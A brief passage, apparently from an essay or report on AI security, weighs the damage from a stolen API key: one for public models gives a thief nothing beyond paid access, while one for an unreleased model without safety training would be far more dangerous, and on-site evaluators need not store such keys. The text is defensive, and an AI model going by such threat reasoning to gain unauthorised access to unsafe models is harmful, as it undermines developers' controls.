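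The stolen key worked only for public models, so it gave the thief only what a paying customer could have bought. A key to an unreleased model without safety training would have been far more dangerous, even though it would not have let the thief copy any weights. Evaluators who use the developer's computers in its offices don't need to keep such a key on their own systems.
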